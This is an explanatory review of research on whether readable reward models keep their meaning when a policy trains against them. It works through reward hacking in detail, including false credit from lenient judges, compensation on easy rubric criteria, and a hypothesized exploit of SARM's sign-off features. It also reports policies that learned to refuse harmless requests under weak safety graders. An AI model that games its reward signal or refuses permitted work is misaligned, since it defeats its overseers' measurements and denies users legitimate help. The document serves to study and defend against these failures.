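# Whether a readable reward model keeps its meaning when a policy is trained against it

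## Background: rewards with readable parts and what training does to them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that its answers suit the people who use it. Developers collect judgments about answers and use them to fit a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. The language model being trained is called the policy because it defines a probability distribution over possible responses to each prompt. Most reward models output a single score without explanation. Some newer ones build the score from parts that a person can read, such as separate scores for accuracy and politeness, or a checklist with a verdict on every line. These rewards are easier to inspect, but it is less clear whether the parts still match their labels after a policy has been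 trained for hundreds of steps to raise them. Most direct tests of this date from 2026.

### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out. The raw material of a reward model is therefore a set of pairs: a prompt x, the answer y that a person preferred, and the answer y′ that the person rejected. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects these choices to scores. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y, then

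P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 2 points gives the higher-scoring answer about 88%. Fitting the model means choosing r so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible, or, equivalently, minimizing the average over all pairs of

loss = −log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)).

When the model ranks a pair correctly with a lead of 2, the pair contributes about 0.13 to the loss. If the model ranks the pair wrongly by the same margin, it contributes about 2.13, so training corrects confident mistakes most strongly. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to every score would leave it unchanged. The reward therefore ranks answers but has no absolute scale.

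r is usually a language model with a small extra layer that reads the internal activations at the last word and outputs one number. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes this construction in detail. For a model such as LLaMA 7B, the activations are a list of 4,096 values. Liu and colleagues note that if this list is held fixed, fitting the extra layer is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two such lists. The coefficients of a logistic regression can normally be read to see what drives the prediction, but these 4,096 inputs have no names, so their coefficients explain nothing to a human reader.

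### Training a policy against the score

Once the reward model exists, the policy π trains to maximize

(average reward of its responses) − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The second term is the KL penalty, weighted by τ. It measures how far the policy has moved from its starting distribution π₀ by averaging, over responses the policy now writes, the logarithm of how much more probable each has become. A response that the starting model would almost never have written adds a lot to the penalty. The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect, and a policy that can drift anywhere may exploit its weaknesses. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of medical and other rubrics, trains without a KL penalty unless otherwise stated.

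Most of the rubric experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same prompt, scores each one, subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses that score above the mean more probable and those below it less probable. If the reward is a weighted sum and one component has the same value for every response in the group, subtracting the mean removes that component, and the update depends only on the components that vary.

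### The general form of a readable reward

A readable reward has K components, K weights and a rule for putting them together:

R(x, y) = A(c1(x, y), …, cK(x, y); w1, …, wK).

Each component c is a score for one named thing. The rule A is the aggregation. Four kinds of component are in use:

- Labelled heads are separate outputs of one reward model, each fitted to human ratings of a named quality such as helpfulness or verbosity.
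- A concept bottleneck is a model that first predicts named concepts and then computes its score from those concepts alone.
- Sparse features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features out of a large dictionary; researchers name the features by looking at the text that activates them.
- A rubric is a list of written criteria for a prompt, each with a weight, and a judge model (a language model with instructions to grade) checks the response against every criterion.

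Lambert reproduces a typical rubric. The prompt asks for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibition on ancient mysteries. The ten criteria run from a hard rule that the response must contain exactly five artifacts to a looser principle that it should avoid irrelevant detail. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, generated rubrics of 7 to 20 items per prompt with a language model and gave each item a category: essential items had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls to avoid 0.9. Every verdict is 0 or 1, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets:

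R = (w1·c1 + … + wK·cK) / (w1 + … + wK).

Gunjal and colleagues call this explicit aggregation. They also tried an implicit version, in which the judge sees the whole rubric and returns a single rating from 1 to 10. The implicit version gave the strongest results overall, but its rating can't be split into parts. The weighted sum offered more control and was easier to interpret, so keeping the reward readable meant accepting weaker results.

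Other rules keep the parts but limit how much a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. A conjunctive rule multiplies the verdicts in a group, so the group earns credit only if every criterion in it is met. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to describe images faithfully, uses a veto in which one confirmed violation of a pitfall criterion cancels the credit for the answer and for the positive criteria.

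The printed weights can mislead even before any training. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats weighting and aggregation as separate choices and shows that equal weights do not produce equal influence when the judge gives graded scores. It defines a criterion's gain as its average score on responses that satisfy it minus its average score on responses that do not. The criterion's real influence is its weight times its gain. Suppose a judge's average score for "gives a date" is 0.9 on responses that satisfy it and 0.1 on those that do not, while the averages for "the explanation is sound" are only 0.6 and 0.4 because soundness is harder to check. With equal weights, the date criterion has four times the influence.

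Rescaling every criterion to the same gain, the obvious fix, made rankings less accurate when Fan and colleagues tested it using ground-truth labels, with Mistral-7B as judge on a fixed dataset. The share of answer groups that the reward ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because dividing by a small gain also magnifies the noise in that criterion. So a person who reads a rubric's weights as a statement of priorities will often be wrong about what the reward favors, and there is no simple correction.

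### Overoptimization

The standard measurement of what happens when a policy trains against an imperfect reward is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used reward models without readable parts. Human judgments were too expensive to collect throughout a training run, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used its scores to label 100,000 pairs of answers, kept a tenth of the pairs for validation, and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and tracked both the proxy score and the gold score.

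At first the two rose together. Then they parted: the proxy score went on rising while the gold score peaked and fell. With d standing for the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

R(d) = d · (α − β · log d).

The coefficient α describes the early gains and β the later damage. The gold score peaks where its slope is zero, at d = e^(α/β − 1), so a modest reduction in β moves the peak a long way out. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, and more comparison data also improved the gold score, but neither removed the peak. In this setup, the KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given d. It made the gold score settle earlier, as stopping the run early would have done. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

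Their explanation of the fall is relevant to readable parts. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent random noise, selecting for a high proxy score selects partly for noise, so true quality rises more slowly than the proxy. Under mild assumptions it still rises, so a drop in the gold score must have another cause. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to distribution shift, in which the policy starts to write text unlike anything in the reward model's training data and old correlations no longer hold. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model will keep giving higher scores to longer answers well past the point at which length helps.

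The experiment's authors acknowledge two limits. The gold score was itself a model's output, so the experiment could not measure any gap between that model's scores and what people want. The policies, from the GPT-3 series, were also too weak to actively manipulate the proxy. The authors advised caution in extrapolating to stronger policies, and today's are far more capable.

Researchers now use the term reward hacking when training raises the proxy reward but fails to raise the quality it stands for, or even lowers it. *RubricArmor* (2026) traces the problem from the 2022 result, through attempts to make learned reward models harder to exploit (for example, by combining several), to the exploitation of rubrics. The same curve has since appeared in training against rubrics. In a medical run in *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), quality peaked around step 240 while the training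 score kept climbing.

Such experiments measure quality with a reference judgment, a stronger or independent assessment that is never used in training. For example, in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) use a panel of three frontier models from different companies and accept a verdict only when all three agree. Each model agrees with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another (around 80 on a 100-point agreement measure). The panel is therefore a better judge than the one used in training, but it still falls short of ground truth.

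### Legibility at rest and under optimization

Almost every check on a readable reward uses answers that were not written to score well on it. Researchers compare the component's score for each answer with a trusted label and report how often the two agree. Mahmoud and colleagues, for example, tested candidate judges on responses from the model they were about to train. On medical criteria, the cheap judge GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of the reference panel 82.9% of the time and gave credit where the panel did not in 10.3% of cases. A stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed 92.1% of the time.

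Those percentages are averages over what the starting model writes, and training can move the policy away from them. If one response in ten earns a point it does not deserve, the training algorithm treats that point like any other, and the habits that earned it become more common. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, where bias includes such things as favoring long or flattering answers. Hacking occurs when optimization increases the bias term while true quality stalls or falls. The bias may be small enough to ignore on fixed text, but under optimization its size depends on how far the policy can increase it, which tests on fixed text do not measure.

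Legibility under optimization is thus a different property, and a readable reward can lose it in more than one way. Three tests separate them:

1. Tracking: on the trained policy's own responses, each score still follows the concept in its label.
2. Coverage: the parts, combined by the aggregation rule, still cover quality, so that a response with a higher total is a better response.
3. Attribution: the breakdown still shows where the reward came from, so that a person who reads the component scores can tell why the total went up.

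A reward can pass one of these and fail another. For example, a checklist of trivial facts might pass on tracking throughout training but fail on coverage from the start.

### Three ways to earn an undeserved reward

An invented case shows the mechanisms. A user writes that her father, who takes the blood thinner warfarin, fell and hit his head this morning and now has a headache. She asks what he can take for the pain. The right answer is that he needs emergency care now, because blood thinners raise the risk of bleeding inside the skull.

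One response says this in two sentences and adds a warning against ibuprofen and aspirin. The other is long and kind. It recommends paracetamol, warns against ibuprofen and aspirin, lists danger signs, and suggests writing down the time of the fall and all his medicines. Near the end it mentions that he should see a doctor if the headache lasts, since he takes a blood thinner.

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer, correct verdicts | Long answer, lenient judge |
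|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends him to emergency care now and gives the blood thinner as the reason | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Warns against ibuprofen and aspirin | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lists danger signs | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Suggests noting the time of the fall and his medicines | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Acknowledges the user's worry | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward (weighted share) | | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Even when every verdict is correct, the long answer wins by 0.7 to 0.5, because three easy criteria together add more to the score than the one decision that matters, although that decision has the largest weight in the rubric. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls this compensation, meaning that a response makes up on easier criteria what it lost on a critical one. If these two answers formed a GRPO group, the long one would get an advantage of +1 and the short one −1, and training would move the policy towards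 the answer that leaves the father at home.

The lenient judge adds false credit by counting a component as satisfied when it is not. The first criterion requires both urgency and a reason. The long answer contains only the reason, but the judge marks the criterion as satisfied. Mahmoud and colleagues call this error a missing conjunct.

Now suppose the long answer also states a daily limit for paracetamol that is twice the real one. No row in the table changes. This is omission, where no component measures a quality that matters, in this case the correctness of the dose. A perfect judge would not help, because the judge scores only what the rubric covers.

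These problems need different remedies. If an answer had to meet the first criterion to earn any reward, the long answer's score would fall from 0.7 to zero under correct verdicts but stay at 1.0 under the lenient judge. A better judge would remove the false credit, but the long answer would still score higher than the short one. With both changes, the short answer would score higher, but a third answer with the right referral and the wrong dose would still lose nothing for the dose.

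False credit fails the tracking test, while compensation and omission fail the coverage test. In the breakdown, compensation shows up as a zero beside the most heavily weighted criterion. False credit shows up as a full mark, which looks the same as success, and omission doesn't show up at all.

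## The case that readable structure makes a reward safer to optimize

Developers of readable reward models see reward hacking as partly a problem of opacity. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) makes the argument most directly. When a reward model returns only a single number, nobody can check why it prefers one answer to another, and a bad reason such as length can stay hidden until a policy has learned to exploit it. The paper gives the example of a reward that can be broken into parts, where helpfulness accounts for 40% of an answer's score and length for 60%. Anyone who saw those figures would suspect a bias towards long answers. If the design also let people change the weights, they could base the score entirely on helpfulness.

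The hope is that people can audit a readable reward by reading its parts, edit it by changing a weight, and limit it to intended concepts, since nothing else can earn points if the score is computed only from named concepts. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) add in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* that opacity makes it hard to tell whether a reward model follows human values or spurious correlations in its training data. The same hope motivates rewards built from probes and *IR³* (2026), which separates clean from hacking features in a reward and penalizes the hacking ones.

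This argument depends on the parts passing the tracking test during training, but the evidence for most of the designs below comes from fixed answers. The best support comes from two 2024 projects that trained policies on readable parts and checked the results against an independent judgment.

### ArmoRM: labelled heads and a gate

Wang and colleagues built their model, ArmoRM, on an existing Llama 3 reward model with 8 billion parameters. They froze that model and fitted 19 labelled heads on top of it to predict ratings for qualities such as correctness, verbosity, honesty, safety and the readability of code. The ratings came from eight datasets with different raters. Helpfulness has two heads because human annotators rated it in one dataset and GPT-4 rated it in another, under different instructions. The meaning of a head's label therefore depends on how a particular group of raters understood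 the word.

A small second network, the gate, reads the prompt and sets the 19 weights, which are never negative and add up to 1. It can give the safety head a large weight when a prompt might draw out a dangerous answer and a small one when the prompt is a maths problem. The policy doesn't write the prompt, so it can't earn an undeserved reward by changing its answer to shift the weights. It can still earn one by exploiting flaws in the heads.

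The heads turned out to have a problem that the 40/60 example leaves out. Most of them correlated strongly with verbosity, so a zero weight on the verbosity head would not have removed the length bias. Longer answers would still have scored higher on helpfulness. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted some of the verbosity score from every head:

r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ · r_verbosity.

They chose each λᵢ so that the corrected score had zero rank correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 64,000 prompts with four answers each. With ordinary linear correlation, the solution would be λᵢ = Cov(rᵢ, r_verbosity) / Var(r_verbosity), the slope of the head's score against the verbosity score.

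That slope describes the answers in UltraFeedback. Suppose a policy learns a kind of padding that raises the helpfulness head's score a lot and the verbosity head's score only a little. The slope for its answers would be steeper, so the correction would be too small and length would increase the reward again. This would be the kind of distribution shift that Gao and colleagues blamed for most of the fall in their gold scores. Wang and colleagues did not train a policy, so they could not test whether this happens to ArmoRM.

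On fixed data, the readable structure did not reduce accuracy. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers. The ordinary reward model that supplied its backbone scored 83.6, and a 340-billion-parameter reward model scored 89.3. Some of the gain over the backbone may come from the detailed ratings ArmoRM was also trained on.

Labels on the outputs do not make the inside of the model easier to follow. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, measured how far up the network the score gap between a preferred and a rejected answer reaches half its final size. In a conventional reward model, this happened about 90% of the way up, whichever quality separated the two answers. In ArmoRM, whose outputs are labelled, it happened earlier on average but varied widely from pair to pair. The library's documentation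 calls this result "messier".

Other researchers have since used ArmoRM for training signal. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) uses a version of UltraFeedback that ArmoRM annotated. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) comes closer to the missing test. It mixes pairs of ArmoRM heads into a preference signal, trains a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy on it, and evaluates the policy with five heads, three of which weren't used in training. But because ArmoRM supplied both the training signal and the evaluation, a higher honesty score can't show whether the honesty head still measures honesty on the trained policy's answers.

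### Heads without labels

Labelled heads need ratings for every quality, and those ratings are expensive. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to find heads in plain comparisons instead. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's activations from the preferred answer's. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, and used each direction as a head. The smaller of their two reward models, Gemma 2B, gives 2,048 heads.

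To name the heads afterwards, Luo and colleagues ran the first 100 on benchmark categories and noted which did best on each. Head 9 chose the better answer in 96.4% of comparisons about humour, compared with 69.0% for a conventional single head. It also tied for first on user-friendliness. Picking the best of 100 heads on a small category inflates the winner's score, and a head that leads on two categories has no obvious name.

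The method's main result is on adapting to a user. Using five labelled examples per category to set the weights raised accuracy on Gemma 2B from 71.4% to 90.0%. A control with 100 random directions, which have no meaning, reached 84.8%, so most of the improvement on this model came from having many directions to reweight. The choice of directions mattered more on the larger Llama 3 8B, where the single head reached 84.4%, random directions at most 87.5%, and the principal components 93.1%.

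Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine each head and that their method does not control what a head means, so some heads could capture harmful preferences. An editor could turn head 9 up or down but would not know what else would change. The heads are therefore adjustable, but not readable in the sense on which the safety argument depends.

### Concept bottlenecks

Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, start from the concepts. They chose ten: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. The reward for answer y to prompt x is

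r(x, y) = w(x) · c(x, y) = w₁(x)c₁(x, y) + … + w₁₀(x)c₁₀(x, y).

As in ArmoRM, the weights depend only on the prompt. Each concept score is a Gaussian distribution whose variance represents the model's uncertainty about that score. The difference between two answers' scores on concept k is then also Gaussian, with mean μₖ(x, y) − μₖ(x, y′) and variance σₖ²(x, y) + σₖ²(x, y′).

Laguna and colleagues used a GPT-4o judge to say which of two answers was better on each concept. Labelling every pair on all ten concepts would be expensive with human annotators, so they used the reward model to select what to label next, in batches of 320 combinations of answer pair and concept. The best selection rule was expected information gain, which favors combinations where plausible versions of the reward model make confident but conflicting predictions, because labels there would resolve the most uncertainty.

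On UltraFeedback, this rule improved concept accuracy faster than random choice did, across five repetitions. Preference accuracy, meaning how often the whole model picked the better answer, was about the same under every rule. Laguna and colleagues present this as better interpretability with no loss of preference accuracy. It also means that preference accuracy is a poor check on the concept scores, because models with less accurate scores predicted preferences about as well.

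The experiment could not test whether the ten concepts are enough. To keep the final reward interpretable, Laguna and colleagues generated the preference labels themselves as a linear combination of the ten concept labels, so nothing outside the list could make one answer better than another. Real users could prefer an answer for reasons the list omits.

They also warn of leakage, a known weakness of concept bottlenecks in which a concept score carries information beyond its concept. A bottleneck forces all reward through the named scores, but it doesn't ensure that only the named concepts affect them. Their model learns concepts and preferences together, with equal emphasis, and leakage can happen in that setting. Suppose users like jokes and no concept covers humour. The model can predict preferences better by giving funny answers slightly higher readability scores. The distortion may be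 too small to notice on ordinary text, but a policy trained against the model could then raise its readability score by joking.

Laguna and colleagues report no policy training, and they use the variance of their concept scores only to choose labels. That variance might also help during policy training, since a run could discount high-variance scores, which ought to be more common on unfamiliar text.

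### SARM: a reward from sparse features

Zhang and colleagues object that a labelled head is itself opaque, because a single "helpfulness" number gives no hint of what produced it. Their model, SARM, breaks the reward into much smaller pieces. They build it in three steps:

1. They run web text through Llama 3 and record the activations halfway up the network at the last token of each sentence, usually a punctuation mark. Earlier research suggested that activations there summarize the sentence.
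2. They train a sparse autoencoder on 50 million such sequences. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama it has 65,536 features, and a rule called TopK keeps the 192 most active and sets the rest to zero.
3. They discard the upper half of Llama, freeze the encoder, and use 80,000 preference pairs to fit one weight per feature, along with the layers beneath the encoder.

The reward is r = w₁z₁ + … + w_M·z_M, where zᵢ is the activation of feature i at the final token of the answer and wᵢ is that feature's weight, so every reward can be traced to at most 192 features. GPT-4o names the features. One that it associated with harmful actions and advice has a negative weight, and one for calculations and programming has a positive weight.

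SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, compared with 72.3 for GPT-4.1 as a judge and 66.5 for ArmoRM. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained encoder with a randomly initialized layer of the same size, the score fell to 68.4, so the pretrained features contribute something that extra parameters alone do not. *SparseRM* (2025) similarly puts a single-layer head on directions that a sparse autoencoder picks out. None of these comparisons tests whether the features match their labels, and Zhang and colleagues caution that their training does not guarantee that features will match the concepts people want. The frozen encoder also offers less protection than it seems to, because the layers that feed it keep changing while the model learns preferences.

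They also tested editing by multiplying the weight of the feature most associated with safe answers by a constant, a, and rescoring the answers in RewardBench 2. Rewards for good answers to safety prompts rose clearly, while rewards for all other answers hardly changed. Some of this follows from arithmetic, since the edit changes an answer's reward by (a − 1)·wᵢ·zᵢ, which is zero wherever the feature is inactive. But the result also shows that the feature was active mainly where it should be, at least on these texts. During training, the same edit would also increase the reward for anything else that activates the feature.

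The paper's abstract refers to "superior alignment performance", but the evidence for this is the benchmark score. Its appendix lists computing time for the autoencoder and the reward model, but none for training a policy. Published runs that train a policy against SARM or the concept-bottleneck model are hard to find.

### A closing line under "ethical considerations"

One of SARM's examples suggests what such a run might reveal. Feature 60427 is labeled "ethical considerations" and has one of the larger positive weights that the paper reports. Zhang and colleagues print three passages that activate it. One is advice never to ask for sensitive information by email, another is a proposal to discuss equality and respect, and the third is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask."

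That sentence has no ethical content. It probably activates the feature because polite refusals often end that way. According to GPT-4o's explanation, the feature nevertheless has no clear deviations from its theme. A second rewarded feature, "guidance and support", also activates on sign-offs, including an offer of further help and a line that ends with "Take care!". SARM takes the reward from the final token of the answer, which is where a sign-off would go.

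A policy trained against SARM might therefore learn to end every answer with a stock offer of help, whatever came before. Nobody seems to have tested this, and it could be wrong. The activation at the last token also reflects earlier text, so the offer may activate the feature strongly only after a refusal. The offer might also push other rewarded features out of the top 192. A simple first test would be to add the offer to a set of good and harmful answers and see whether the scores rise. If they rose for both, a training run could show whether a policy learns to add the offer on its own. If it did, an auditor reading the breakdown would see more reward for ethical considerations, which would look like an improvement.

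### A reward made of length, repetition and relevance

Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, did train policies on a reward that anyone can read. They built it from simple formulas and added parts until the policy's score on a separate gold reward model, Starling-RM-34B, rose along with the proxy. The parts were:

- length, the number of words divided by 100;
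- non-repetition, the share of three-word sequences in the answer that are distinct;
- relevance, the similarity between the prompt and the answer according to a text-retrieval model.

They multiplied the parts together. In the final version, they also used GPT-4 to sort the prompts into two types. The reward for open-ended prompts kept all three parts. For closed-ended prompts, such as a question about how many films a series has, they dropped length and rewarded similarity to a reference answer.

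They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models for up to 5,000 steps using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a KL penalty. Every 500 steps, they computed the proxy and gold scores on 805 test prompts. When length was the only part of the proxy, the gold score rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell steadily while the proxy score kept climbing. The table gives the results for one of their two training sets. The second column gives the rank correlation between proxy and gold scores during training. For the win rate, GPT-4 compared the trained models' responses with those of an older OpenAI model. The last column measures overlap with reference answers on unseen language tasks.

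| Reward used in training | Correlation with gold score | Win rate (%) | Score on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | 23.2 | 34.9 |
| Length | −0.58 | 24.1 | 7.4 |
| Length × non-repetition | 0.63 | 41.6 | 13.1 |
| Length × non-repetition × relevance | 0.86 | 41.5 | 22.6 |
| Final version with two prompt types | 0.97 | 37.2 | 34.9 |
| Starling-RM-34B itself | | 44.0 | 17.3 |

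The length-only run shows how two of the tests in the background section differ. The component passed the tracking test at every step because a word count always measures length. The reward failed the coverage test because length is a small part of quality, so training led to overoptimization even though the component was measured perfectly.

The later rows are good evidence for editing the reward. After each failure, Kim and Seo added the part that seemed to be missing, and the next policy did better on the gold score. The policy trained on the final reward also lost less performance on other tasks than the one trained on the opaque model, Starling-RM-34B, which won more comparisons but lost half its score on those tasks. Part of that advantage comes from the reference answers, which Starling-RM-34B did not have. Multiplying the parts of the reward instead of adding them also helped a little.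 The policy trained on the added version wrote longer answers (199 tokens on average against 165) and scored 31.4 on the other tasks instead of 34.9.

The support for auditing is weaker. Kim and Seo noticed repetition and irrelevance in the policy's answers, and they used the gold score to tell when a reward had failed. The breakdown of a length-only reward would have shown only that answers were getting longer. Kim and Seo also chose the reward's parts to raise one gold reward model's score, so that model's agreement with the finished reward is partly a result of that choice. They note that this model may not reflect the true quality of answers.

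Their final reward picked the better answer in only 59.5% of RewardBench comparisons, against 85.1% for Starling-RM-34B. Yet on this training set, a policy trained against it beat one trained against UltraRM-13B, an opaque reward model that scored 70.6% on the same benchmark. If a reward with such poor accuracy on fixed answers can train a competitive policy, then the other designs' benchmark scores, such as SARM's 73.6 on the newer benchmark, are weak evidence of how policies trained against them would turn out.

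### OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, report the largest of these early tests, on models up to roughly the size of GPT-4. OpenAI wanted its models to refuse dangerous requests briefly and without moralizing, and to stop refusing harmless ones. The researchers wrote that policy as propositions, which are yes-or-no statements such as "contains a short apology" or "criticizes the user's request". A language model acting as grader estimated the probability that each was true of an answer. The total reward was

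R = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + … + w_N·φ_N,

where R_helpful is the score of an ordinary, opaque reward model for helpfulness and each φ is a proposition's probability or a value computed from several of them. There were about 20 of these for each type of request. The researchers fitted the weights to synthetic answers that they could rank from the policy itself, such as a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and one answer with forbidden content.

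Researchers compared the trained policy with one whose reward model had learned safety from human ratings, and with a third that had no safety training. The researchers who judged the results did not know which model had written each answer.

| Policy | Answers without unsafe content (%) | Harmless requests not refused (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6 | 98.1 | 95.8 |
| Human safety ratings | 100.0 | 84.7 | 91.7 |
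| Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two columns. Rule-Based Rewards scored slightly lower on safety than human ratings but avoided most of the needless refusals. The human evaluation used 353 prompts, only 70 of which called for a firm refusal.

An accident during the project supports the argument about opacity. The first policy that Mu and colleagues trained on human safety ratings refused every harmless request in the evaluation. The cause was the comparison data, in which only a third of the harmless prompts included a refusal as an example of a bad answer. As a result, the reward model scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. Safety data made up 1% of the reward model's training set, and nobody noticed the gap until the run was over. With Rule-Based Rewards, a refusal of a harmless request loses points directly. After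 the researchers repaired the human data, adding the propositions to the reward model trained on it cut needless refusals by a further 16% in medium-sized models.

The researchers also checked whether the policy had merely learned to satisfy the grader, a problem that some of their automatic metrics could hide because they used the same propositions as training. On 790 unsafe prompts from real users, the proposition-based metric rated 96.0% of the trained policy's answers safe, and Llama Guard 2, a separate safety classifier from Meta, rated 95.2% safe. The gap was similar for the policy trained on human ratings rather than the propositions (99.8% and 98.8%). If the policy trained on the propositions had learned to exploit flaws in the grader, its gap should have been wider.

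This is the strongest evidence that a policy can train on the readable parts of a reward without those parts losing their meaning, but the conditions were favorable. Most of the propositions describe easily recognized things, such as an apology or a refusal, and Mu and colleagues expect more difficulty with subjective tasks like essay writing. The policy saw each safety prompt only once, so it had little chance to learn to exploit loopholes. The opaque helpfulness score also contributed to the result, since needless refusals increased slightly when the researchers removed it on safety prompts.

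The result also depended on the grader. On hand-labelled answers, the largest grader judged propositions correctly 93.6% of the time, the next largest 74.8%, and the smallest 43.8%, worse than a coin toss. With the propositions held fixed, medium-sized policies trained against weaker graders refused more harmless requests. With the smallest graders, the reward seems to have mainly encouraged refusal, even though the written rules penalized refusing harmless requests.

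## The case that policies exploit the weakest component

In OpenAI's runs with weak graders, the written rules stayed readable, but the policy learned from the graders' verdicts. Training raises the total reward, and a point from one component counts as much as a point from any other. A policy therefore tends to collect points wherever they are easiest to get, and a reward with 20 components has 20 possible sources of easy points.

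"Weakest" can mean three different things here:

- Cheap: the policy can satisfy the component with little change to what it already writes. A reminder to drink water is cheaper than a correct decision about whether someone needs an ambulance.
- Easy to fake: the judge often gives false credit for the component.
- Unbounded: the component's score has no ceiling, so one extreme value can outweigh everything else in the sum.

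Each weakness needs its own repair. A cap on the score, for example, would do nothing about false credit.

### The ideal policy for a sum

The objective from the background section, the average reward minus τ times the KL penalty, has an exact solution. For a single prompt, the quantity to maximize is

Σ_y π(y) · [R(y) − τ · log(π(y) / π₀(y))].

Define a new policy π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/τ) / Z, where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this definition for R(y) and substituting the result turns the objective into

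τ · log Z − τ · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL distance is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the best policy. It is the starting policy with every response reweighted by the exponential of its reward. Statisticians call this reweighting an exponential tilt.

When the reward is a weighted sum, the exponential of the sum is a product with one factor for each component:

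π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(w1·c1(y)/τ) · … · exp(wK·cK(y)/τ).

Suppose that every component is a yes-or-no verdict and that the verdicts are independent of one another under the starting policy. Each component can then be worked out separately. If the judge credits a component with probability p before training, the probability under the ideal policy is

p′ = p·e^(w/τ) / (p·e^(w/τ) + 1 − p).

The odds p/(1 − p) are multiplied by e^(w/τ). Components with equal weights get the same factor, regardless of what they measure or whether the credit is deserved.

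*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to split even a single opaque score into additive concept terms, which also requires the independence assumption. Real criteria are rarely independent. A longer answer tends to satisfy several at once, so a policy that lengthens its answers to satisfy one criterion will often satisfy others as well.

Training only approximates the ideal policy, and *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) tested how closely. Given a separate policy for each component, the formula predicts the policy for any weighted sum by raising each policy's ratio to the starting policy π₀ to the power of that component's weight, then multiplying the results into π₀. *PoEM* compared these predictions with policies trained by reinforcement learning on the combined rewards. On maths problems with one reward for correctness and another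 for response length, the prediction came within 1.3 percentage points of the trained policy's accuracy and within 15 tokens of its average length. The best policy trained on a single component was off by up to 10 points or 88 tokens.

One set of these runs used ArmoRM's helpfulness and harmlessness heads. For all three combinations, the predicted policy was closer to the trained one than the starting policy was. Hamidieh and colleagues measured rewards and distances between policies, so their results can't show whether the helpfulness head still measured helpfulness. They also warn that with a new reward, a policy might exploit rare responses that their samples missed, as often happens in reward hacking.

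### A worked example with two criteria

An invented example shows what the formula implies for false credit. Criteria A and B have equal weight, and e^(w/τ) is 20. Before training, 80% of the policy's responses meet A, and the judge falsely credits another 5% with meeting it. B is harder, so only 2% of responses meet it, and the judge falsely credits another 18%.

| Share of responses (%) | A before | A after | B before | B after |
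|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly met | 80 | 93 | 2 | 8 |
| Falsely credited | 5 | 6 | 18 | 75 |
| Credited in total | 85 | 99 | 20 | 83 |

Credit for A rises by 14 points and credit for B by 63, so B accounts for about 82% of the gain. The tilt multiplies honest and false credit for B by the same factor, so nine-tenths of B's credit is false both before and after. But B now makes up a much larger part of all credit, so the false share across the two criteria doubles, from 22% to 44%, even though the judge never changed. A test of the judge on the starting model's responses would have found only the 22% figure.

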